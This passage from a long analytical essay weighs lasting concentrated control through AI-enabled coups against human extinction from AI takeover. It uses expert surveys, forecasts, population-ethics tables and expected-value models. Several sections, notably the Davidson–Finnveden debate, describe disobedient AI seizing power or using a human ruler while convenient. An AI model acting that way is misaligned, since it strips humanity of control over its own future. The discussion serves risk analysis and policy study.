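Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), explain why such beings might count for a great deal. Anyone with enough computing power could copy a digital mind in minutes, whereas a human takes years to raise. A digital mind might cost less to run than a person costs to feed, and it might think fast enough to experience many years in one calendar year. Designers might also give it more intense pleasures or pains than a human brain can feel. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring these minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that giving them everything they could benefit from might be disastrous for humans. Their argument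 also weakens the earlier conclusion that rulers barely count, since a ruler who enhanced his own mind might reach a welfare in the thousands.

People disagree about whether any computer system could have welfare. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that developers should start preparing. In 2025, Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations as a precaution, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. In its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic still treats the question as open.

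The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), points out that developers train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot that describes its feelings may only be imitating people who have them. He also warns that AI could become conscious in a form too unfamiliar for people to recognise. No current test can decide between these possibilities.

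Uncertainty about whether digital minds have welfare reduces their weight in an expected-value calculation, but large numbers of them can cancel that reduction. If there is a 10% chance that the systems have welfare, the threshold in the example moves from −0.05 to −5/(0.1 × 100), or −0.5. With a million systems for each human and a 1% chance, it is −0.0005. Some readers will take this as a reason to worry about digital minds, and others as a reason to distrust a method in which the result depends almost entirely on a group that probably has no welfare.

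Even if digital minds can suffer, designers who had the choice might build workers that enjoy their work, provided this cost nothing. But an owner who did not believe they felt anything would have no reason to check whether they were suffering, and training that relied on something like pain could affect billions of copies before anybody noticed. This is one way that concentrated control could become an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. AI systems that had wiped out humanity might also create digital minds that suffer, so these minds count against a hierarchy only to the extent that they would fare worse there than after extinction.

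Animals raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Farmers keep more than 25 billion chickens at any one time, about three for each human, and many live in severe confinement. If each chicken counted as much as a person, and humans were at +5, the combined average would be negative once chickens fell below about −1.7. Most people would give a chicken less weight than that, but they disagree on how much less. A single ruler could abolish or expand factory farming, while human extinction would end it.

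### Which hierarchies would fall below zero

Poverty and powerlessness alone would probably not push the average below zero. If a score of 2 on the wellbeing scale counts as zero, a regime whose subjects were as badly off as people in Sierra Leone now would average about +1.25. If it also kept 1% of them in camps at −30, the average would fall to about +0.9. A richer surveillance state, with wellbeing like China's, would average about +4. Such a future could still be a terrible loss compared with what humanity might have achieved, even if it was better than no future for most people in it.

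Average wellbeing is likely to be negative if most people live in conditions like those on a slave plantation or in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, with hunger, exhausting work and the constant threat of death. Mass solitary confinement or widespread torture would also make a negative average likely, and a much smaller share of victims might be enough if the worst suffering is many times as bad as ordinary life is good. If a regime kept its subjects permanently on the edge of starvation, the average could be above or below zero, depending on how well people adapted and whether they still had families and friends.

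Full automation would make forced human labour unprofitable, so mass suffering among humans would mostly require a ruler who was cruel, fanatical or still afraid of his subjects. A regime without any of these motives could still run an economy on the forced labour of digital minds, because their work would be useful to it.

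## What experts and the public say about likelihood and value

A hierarchy with negative average welfare matters to a decision only in proportion to how likely it is. AI-backed world rule has never happened, so researchers rely on opinions. Many surveys have asked about human extinction, but most estimates for lasting tyranny come from a few individuals explaining their guesses.

### Estimates of lasting tyranny

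Caplan, who put the probability of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, also gave several conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours reproduces. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3% if parents remain free to choose and 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively.

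On these numbers, Caplan gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 20% × 25% already equals his full 5%. Someone who gave a world state only a 2% chance, and expected the number of countries to hold steady otherwise, would get 0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that, of a long list of threats that included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause, so the possibility of a regime run by AI probably contributed little to his 5%.

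80,000 Hours roughly estimated that, over the next century or so, there is a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then try to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three figures, and raising only the last to 50% would give about 3%. It chose a low chance of success partly because it expects people to resist fiercely, so the estimate would be too low if it reassured people and they did nothing.

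Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries, close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. The agreement means little because Caplan's estimate depends mainly on whether countries merge, while 80,000 Hours focuses mostly on AI, which could bring most of the danger within a few decades.

Davidson has given a much higher figure for a different event, an AI-enabled coup in the United States. In an interview with Gus Docker, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the chance was "10% or something" over the next 30 years. He thought existing political trends without AI would give perhaps 2%. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number but said he couldn't rule out a coup.

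In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gave the same 10% for the United States, this time without specifying a time period, and called it "very made up". It was also roughly his probability for AI takeover. To explain the figure, he imagined two doubtful steps, such as a company executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. If each has a 40% chance, the combined probability is 16%. He added that the answer should perhaps be higher because a head of state could also attempt a coup. Two independent routes at 16% each would give about 29%, so his reasoning is consistent with figures up to about three times the 10% he gave.

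Davidson's 10% would become 1% if one in ten such coups led to lasting control of the world, and 5% if half did. Coups elsewhere would add to this. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at greater risk than the United States because their leaders already hold so much power.

An expert panel has assessed the broader danger of centralised power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that 18 of these had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The centralisation of power was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

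The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A monopoly that overcharged its customers for a few years could cause financial losses that large without ruling anyone. The panel's answer suggests that experts take concentrated power seriously, but it isn't an estimate of how likely such power is to become coercive or permanent.

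### Estimates of extinction

The largest regular source of extinction estimates is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Katja Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

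AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

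The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, and neither figure describes a consensus. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%, their median is 10% and their mean is 18.2%.

Researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Between 69% and 72% thought authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and similar shares said the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools and about growing inequality. Only 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers suggest that many researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. But the answers can't be converted into a probability of lock-in, because a researcher who dislikes existing government surveillance could give the same answer as one who fears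 a permanent world dictatorship.

Some estimates cover only extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts on AI gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, which would include a world where only a dictator and a few thousand other people survived.

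Several people who work on advanced AI give far higher figures. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. In interviews reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and say the twelve shown so far are not representative.

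Hubinger's figure is more than 26 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period. Four years of rapid progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but Hubinger and the superforecasters also differ in what they know, whom they talk to and how they reason about events that have never happened.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, and the question as reported had no time limit.

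| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government lasting at least 1,000 years | Starts within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | About a century | 0.3% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
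| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | A decade | Over 10% |

A modeller comparing extinction with a hierarchy needs to know how likely one is relative to the other. If we use only the table's figures for one outcome or the other, and ignore the different periods they cover, lasting tyranny could be anywhere from 0.03 times as likely as extinction (0.3% against 10%) to 13 times as likely (5% against 0.38%). Averaging these figures into one best estimate would hide how little is known, but a modeller can instead try many values in the range and report which ones change the result.

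### How the questions blur the comparison

Suppose Anna and Ben both answer 10% when AI Impacts asks how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is. Anna means a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, while Ben means 1% and 9%. A government then proposes to put all advanced AI under one authority, and both expect this to halve the risk of extinction but double the risk of tyranny.

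| | Extinction before | Tyranny before | Extinction after | Tyranny after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9% | 1% | 4.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Ben | 1% | 9% | 0.5% | 18% | 18.5% |

The proposal lowers Anna's total risk and nearly doubles Ben's, yet they gave the same survey answer. Even Anna could oppose the proposal if she thought tyranny was much worse than extinction, and the survey would not show that either.

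It isn't clear whether a tyranny run by humans belongs in a category that merges extinction with loss of human control. Some researchers might include it because nearly everyone would have lost power, and others might leave it out because a human would still be in control. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of "human control over the future" before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Read literally, that wording would leave out a human dictator.

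Newspapers often simplify the category further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many headlines in early 2024 that reported researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question behind that number also covered disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks its forecasters' accuracy, avoids some of this vagueness. In late spring 2026, it asked people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Anyone could check whether that had happened. But the definition includes a disaster from which humanity recovered within a generation and excludes a regime that enslaved everyone but killed few people.

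Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade. If the same risk continued for a century, the chance of extinction would reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A researcher who answers 10% to a question with no end date may mean that the risk is 10% for all time. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly gave respondents different versions of the question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that the medians in 2023 were all 5% or 10%. It reasons correctly that a 5% risk within a century implies a risk of at least 5% overall, but it is odd that the answers for a century and for all time were so similar. Perhaps most researchers expect the danger to come soon, or they may have picked a round number that felt suitably small and paid little attention to the dates.

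Small samples add random error. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 30% found it highly plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

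A survey's mean answer may depend more on who chooses to reply than on how many do. About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and the mean among those who did was 18.3%. If the others would have answered 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 6.3%. If they would have answered like the people who replied, it would still be 18.3%. In an extreme case, organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5%, presumably in large part because worried people go to such events.

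Selection bias could also make survey results too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be over-represented among AI researchers. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

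Small changes in wording can shift answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave even odds that machines could take over every task was 69 years earlier than the date for every *occupation*. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. An open question can also give a very different impression of what researchers believe. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The studies don't contradict each other, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still name misinformation first.

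### How bad people think each outcome would be

Experts who compare the two outcomes usually do so briefly. 80,000 Hours calls stable totalitarianism "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", but does not say what share of lives would have to be miserable for this to be true. Davidson, like Herd, expects a group to be less dangerous than a single ruler. He says on The Cognitive Revolution that rule by ten people would be worse than rule by a hundred. On AXRP he says the judgement also depends on what one cares about, because a coup in a weak country might hardly affect who controls the far future but still be awful for the people who live there.

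The surveys of AI researchers do not help settle the dispute over whether some forms of disempowerment are about as bad as extinction, because asking about "similarly" severe disempowerment presupposes that some are.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked ordinary people about value more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Their experiments involved 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. The main one adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the difference in badness was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction.

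Someone who counts only deaths should choose the step from nobody dying to 80% of people dying as the worse one, because four times as many people die in it as in the step from 80% to everyone. Someone who cares about all the generations that could follow the survivors should choose the step from 80% to extinction. Only about 23% of participants chose the step to extinction as worse.

Schubert and colleagues showed other participants altered versions. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, about 44% thought extinction made the bigger difference. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, about 47% did. A reminder to think about long-term consequences raised the share to about half. The share rose most, to about 77%, when participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future far better than the present, with no war or crime and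 much less suffering.

The last two versions are the most useful to compare because both drew attention to the long term. Most of the rise from about half to 77% therefore probably came from the promise of a better life for future people, though some of it may have come from the better future also being explicitly described as very long. People seem to judge extinction partly by the good future it would prevent.

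None of the five versions described a future worse than the present, so the experiment did not test whether fewer people would mind extinction if the survivors faced permanent tyranny. No other survey or forecast described above asked people to choose between extinction and a lasting dystopia either. The 23% and 77% figures therefore do not measure how many people would prefer one to the other.

Research on population size gives some indirect evidence. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues reported nine experiments with 5,776 people. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They also thought a population was worth having overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. Many would therefore presumably see little value in a hierarchy with a miserable majority, even if the minority at the top were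 very happy.

Such answers are evidence about what people value, and a government that had to choose between the two risks might have good democratic reasons to ask for them. They cannot establish how people would fare under the rule of a few, because the respondents were imagining lives they had never lived. The answers can also be inconsistent. Some participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if those people suffered less than everyone else, because this raised average welfare. When Caviola and colleagues prompted participants to reflect, the participants gave more weight to total welfare, which the added people lowered.

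## Expected-value models of concentrated control and extinction

Available forecasts of how likely lasting tyranny is compared with extinction differ by a factor of several hundred. A model can't settle that disagreement, but it can be used to find the probabilities and values at which one choice becomes better than another. In the simplest model, a good future, in which power stays widely shared, is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and lasting concentrated control is worth *v*, which may be positive or negative.

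MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, interprets such numbers by comparing gambles. In an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and near-term extinction is better than getting the lesser one for certain. By that definition, a *v* of 0.5 means that concentrated control is as good as a coin toss between the good future and extinction, and a *v* of −1 means that certain extinction is as good as a coin toss between the good future and concentrated control. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a person can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to take it on everyone else's behalf.

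### The break-even value of control

Suppose that AI takeover will kill everyone with probability *a*, and that otherwise the future will be good. The expected value is

(1 − a) × 1 + a × 0 = 1 − a.

Now suppose that handing control to a few people would certainly prevent the AI takeover. The result is worth *v*, so control has the higher expected value only if

v > 1 − a.

Control is therefore worth accepting only if it loses at most a share *a* of the good future's value. If *a* is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate, *v* would have to exceed 0.996, so even a mild tyranny would not be worth accepting. If *a* is 50%, a hierarchy that preserved just over half the value would be worth accepting.

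This is the most favourable case for control, because it assumes control removes all the risk. If a risk *r* remains, the condition becomes *v*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *a*. With *a* at 20% and *r* at 10%, *v* has to exceed 0.89 instead of 0.80. If the struggle for control adds as much risk as control later removes, *r* equals *a* and *v* has to exceed 1.

If *v* is negative, control is never worth accepting, because 1 − *a* can't fall below zero. On expected value alone, even people certain that AI would otherwise kill everyone should then prefer extinction.

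### If human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover

When Davidson introduced *AI-Enabled Coups* on an online forum in 2025, he wrote that the case for working to prevent coups would be strong even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. On AXRP, he ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance but first in the value of additional work. If human takeover were a tenth as bad, additional work on coups would be more valuable only if an extra researcher could reduce the probability of human takeover by more than ten times as much as they could reduce the probability of AI takeover.

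A commenter objected that the premise could support the opposite conclusion. If AI takeover destroys nearly all the future's value and human takeover destroys a tenth of it, *v* is 0.9. A human takeover that pre-empted an AI takeover would then be an improvement whenever *a* was above 10%. The commenter thought that most people who had considered AI risk carefully would put it higher than that, so for them a coup might be one of the best things that could happen. Davidson's own rough figure for AI takeover was about 10%, which is exactly the break-even point. (He doesn't accept the premise, since he thinks human takeover might be worse than AI takeover.)

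Finnveden, who wrote the report with Davidson and Hadshar, agreed that the risk of AI takeover would probably be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the race between developers within that country. It would also be evidence that the AI was obedient, because the AI could have kept power but gave it to the person who ordered the coup. But he argued that the same evidence undermines the objection, because human coups would succeed mostly in worlds where AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Someone attempting a coup has to trust AI with enormous power and can't use many humans to supervise it, since most would oppose the plan. If the AI is disobedient, it will probably take power for itself.

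An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the risk of AI takeover is 2% if it is easy and 38% if it is hard, so the overall risk is 20%. If human coups were equally likely to succeed in both cases, a coup that prevented AI takeover would raise expected value from 0.80 to 0.90. If coups succeed only where AI is easy to control, the relevant risk is 2%, and the same coup would lower expected value from 0.98 to 0.90.

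Another commenter doubted that a successful coup would leave the risk of AI takeover much lower. The commenter argued that countries might keep competing after the coup, and that disobedient AI might keep using a human ruler while he was convenient. In the commenter's view, a world that had failed to stop a coup, which hardly anyone wants, had probably neglected AI safety as well. Finnveden replied that AI capable of a coup might soon be able to end the international race too, though not if the leading countries were nearly tied. He also conceded that the answer depends partly on definitions. If a dictator believes he is in charge but his AI is certain to replace him, people could reasonably call the event either a human takeover or an AI takeover.

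I find Finnveden's argument more persuasive as a reason to distrust a single figure for *a* than as proof that the figure is low. An AI's obedience during a coup is some evidence that it is safe, but a society careless enough to allow a coup is also more likely to have been careless about AI safety.

### Policies that trade one risk for the other

Governments don't usually have to choose between a certain dictatorship and a gamble on extinction. More often, a policy changes both risks slightly. If it lowers the probability of extinction by *x* and raises the probability of concentrated control by *y*, the change in expected value is

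x − y(1 − v).

One example is the proposal to put all advanced AI under one authority, which Anna and Ben both expected to halve the risk of extinction and double the risk of tyranny. For Anna, who mostly feared extinction, *x* is 4.5 percentage points and *y* is 1, so the proposal is an improvement unless *v* is below −3.5. For Ben, who mostly feared tyranny, *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 9, so it makes things worse unless *v* is above 0.94. Two people who estimate the same total risk could therefore disagree about the proposal at almost any value of *v* that people argue over.

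The same formula applies in reverse to policies against coups. If *v* is 0.9, a measure that cuts the risk of human takeover by 2 percentage points does net harm if it raises the risk of AI takeover by more than 0.2 points. If *v* is −0.5, the same measure is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of AI takeover by less than 3 points.

Finnveden concluded that people who think human takeover is only a tenth as bad should examine each measure separately. If governments required many more audits of AI systems to prevent coups, the audits would also reveal dangerous AI, but other measures could increase the risk of AI takeover. Davidson replied to the first commenter that most of the measures he favoured would reduce both risks. Better security, for example, would make it harder for any human or AI to tamper with a system. He also thought that the prospect of a coup made AI more dangerous,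 because it raised the rewards of winning the race and because disobedient AI could gain influence by helping ambitious people against their rivals. The only clear conflict he identified was over a single national project, which he guessed would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely.

If he is right about most measures, governments can adopt them without deciding how bad tyranny would be. They need an estimate of *v* mainly when deciding whether to centralise control of AI.

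### A small chance of a cruel regime

So far *v* has been a single number, but nobody knows who would end up in control. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the regime is cruel and worth −*k*, and that it is otherwise worth 0.5. The mean value of concentrated control is

0.5(1 − q) − qk,

which is negative when

k > 0.5(1 − q)/q.

| Chance of a cruel regime (*q*) | *k* at which the mean is zero | Mean value if *k* = 10 | Control is better if *a* exceeds |
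|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 499.5 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 0.395 | 60.5% |
| 5% | 9.5 | −0.025 | Never |
| 10% | 4.5 | −0.55 | Never |

The last two columns assume that a cruel regime is ten times as bad as the good future is good. Herd's estimate of a 1% to 10% chance of very bad outcomes covers the last three rows, so the mean could be positive or negative on his figures. A cruel minority of rulers can affect the decision even when the mean is positive. With *q* at 1%, the risk of AI takeover that would justify control rises from 50% to 60.5%.

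Setting *k* at 49.5 is a very strong claim. Someone who accepts it should prefer certain extinction, valued at 0, to a 98% chance of the good future and a 2% chance of the cruel regime, because the expected value of that gamble is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49.5 = −0.01. Whether any regime could be that bad depends on how many beings suffer and how intensely.

Pain may be able to reach greater intensity than pleasure, at least in humans. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. A predator can end an animal's chance of having descendants within minutes, but nothing can improve that chance by a comparable amount as quickly, so evolution made extreme pain easier to cause than extreme pleasure. The paper adds that other beings, perhaps digital ones, could have joys as intense as the worst pains. A ruler who could design minds might create beings that feel such joys or beings that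 feel such pains.

Little research has examined how much experiences can vary in intensity. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a few experiences may be far more intense than the rest. However, people's sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. If pleasure and pain work the same way, the most intense experiences would be less extreme than they first appear.

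MacAskill estimates in draft work that, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. If a cruel regime contained as many suffering beings as the good future contained happy ones, and their feelings were equally strong, *k* would be between 4 and 10. The mean would then be negative if the chance of such a regime were above roughly 11% for *k* = 4, or 5% for *k* = 10. MacAskill suspects, though he is far from certain, that securing good outcomes is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

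Scale could matter more than intensity. Suppose a good civilisation uses 10% of its resources to support happy minds. A ruler who used 50% of the same resources to create minds that suffered ten times as intensely would produce a *k* of 5 × 10 = 50, but if he used only 0.1%, *k* would be 0.1. A sadist with a few thousand victims would therefore fall far short of 49.5. Reaching that level would take a ruler who wanted suffering on a vast scale, or one who did not care that his economy produced it.

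### How population ethics changes the verdict

Philosophers disagree about how to add up the value of lives, and the disagreement can reverse the ranking of concentrated control and extinction even when everybody accepts the same facts. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, each with a lifetime welfare of 2. If humanity survives under a lasting hierarchy, another 100 billion people will live, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, so their lives will be worth living but half as good as past ones.

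If survival adds 100 billion lives with a welfare of 1 to 100 billion lives that average 2, the total view, which sums everyone's welfare, counts a rise from 200 billion to 300 billion. On the average view, extinction would be better, because survival lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive level from each life's welfare before summing. With a level of 0.5, each new life adds 0.5 to the total, but with a level of 1.5, each subtracts 0.5.

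Suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight, so applying them requires separate estimates of the happiness and suffering in each life. Suppose a life in the past had 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while a life in the future has 3 and 2. If suffering counts double, the past life is worth 1 and the future life is worth −1.

| View | Value if humanity ends now | Value if the hierarchy continues | Better outcome |
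|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 billion | 300 billion | Hierarchy |
| Average over all lives | 2 | 1.5 | Extinction |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 150 billion | 200 billion | Hierarchy |
| Critical level of 1.5 | 50 billion | 0 | Extinction |
| Suffering counts double | 100 billion | 0 | Extinction |

The average view's verdict depends, awkwardly, on how well people lived long ago. If past lives had averaged −5, adding 100 billion lives at −1 would raise the average to −3, and the average view would favour a hierarchy in which nobody had a life worth living. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to theories that cap total value for a similar reason, since it seems absurd that the welfare of ancient societies should affect what people should do today. Economists often avoid the problem by averaging separately at each moment. In the earlier example, every future year would then have a positive average,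 and survival would be better.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On the simplest version, people who might have been born lose nothing by not existing, so extinction is bad because it kills the roughly eight billion people alive now. If each would otherwise live another 40 years at +1 unit of welfare a year, they lose 320 billion units in total, and a hierarchy that gave them those years would be better than extinction. It would matter little whether the hierarchy lasted 40 years or a million.

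Many people who like this view also think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, even though they see no duty to create happy people. Counting miserable future lives but not happy ones can change the answer. Suppose 1% of the 100 billion future people live for 50 years at −10 a year. They lose 500 billion units, which the happiness of the other 99 billion can't offset on this view, and which outweighs the 320 billion that present people gain.

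On the total view, a hierarchy could also be worth very little even if everyone in it were happy. If a ruler kept a million happy companions and a free civilisation would have had 100 billion equally happy people, the hierarchy would have only a hundred-thousandth of the total welfare, though the average at each moment would be the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a critical-level view could give a negative value to a future full of happy digital minds, if each ran only briefly and so had little lifetime welfare.

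On the total, critical-level and suffering-focused views, a hierarchy is worse than extinction if the lives in it are clearly not worth living. The views differ most when life in the hierarchy is bleak but still worth living, and evidence on wellbeing under existing authoritarian governments suggests that this case is likely.

### Bostrom's rule and futures of intermediate value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, maxipok, that would avoid most of these calculations. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had earlier argued that for a utilitarian who adds up total welfare and is neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

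Maxipok can't rank a worthless tyranny against extinction, because neither outcome is OK. It also doesn't distinguish a free civilisation from a stunted hierarchy that falls just short of catastrophe. Replacing a 1% risk of extinction with the certainty of such a hierarchy would therefore count as an improvement under maxipok.

The rule would still be a good guide if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, because *v* would then be close to 0 or 1 and the values in between would rarely matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons to expect futures to divide this way.

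Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. The paper argues that a dictator might learn what was right and not care, or could make sure he never heard arguments that might change his mind. This objection is especially strong for concentrated control, because a society with many independent groups has more chances to notice a mistake.

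Value may instead have a low upper limit, so that most surviving civilisations come close to it. The paper finds it implausible that badness has a similar limit, and gives the example of a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, a person facing the smaller hell should swap it for a gamble between painless extinction and the larger hell only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. Without a lower limit, futures could range from slightly bad to appalling, and it would be worth making a terrible regime less terrible.

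Alternatively, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, so that only a civilisation devoted to it would have much value. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether this is true, but argues that different groups may divide the universe's resources between them. If one group with 30% of the resources put them to the best use and the others produced nothing of value, the future would have 30% of its potential value, which is neither near zero nor near the maximum.

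That reply depends on power staying divided. Under a single ruler, one set of values would govern everything, so outcomes might fall closer to the two extremes. The ruler could still divide his resources between moral aims and monuments, but his subjects would have none of their own to contribute.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue on other grounds that futures can fall far short without an obvious disaster. They model a future's value as the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how many people exist. If a future scores 0.8 on each of five factors, its value is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it scores 0.1 on one factor and 1 on the others, its value is 0.1. Even a rich, happy hierarchy could lose most of its value through one serious moral mistake that nobody could correct.

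They acknowledge an uncomfortable consequence of this conclusion. Under their definition of value, people should sometimes prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of a future that seems truly wonderful. Many readers will think this shows that the wonderful future is worth more than the theory allows.

The argument also complicates the claim that the good future is worth 1. MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, the future will probably achieve less than 10% of its potential. Using 80% and 10% as example figures, he calculates that removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best future's value. Making the future perfect in every case where humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, or 36 times as much.

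If an ordinary free future achieves only 10% of what is possible, *v* could be greater than 1. Suppose a single ruler has a 5% chance of having exactly the right values and achieving everything possible, which is ten times as good as the ordinary future. That chance alone would contribute 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to *v*. An optimist could therefore defend concentrated control as a gamble on reaching the best possible future. Whether free societies can expect to do better depends partly on whether people with different values can cooperate.

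### What rulers lose when there is nobody to trade with

In a podcast interview, MacAskill gave several reasons to expect a dictatorship to turn out badly, including the kind of person likely to win power. He also thought that moral progress depends on people having to defend their views in public, and that a dictatorship would lose the benefits of moral trade, in which people with different moral aims exchange things so that each achieves more.

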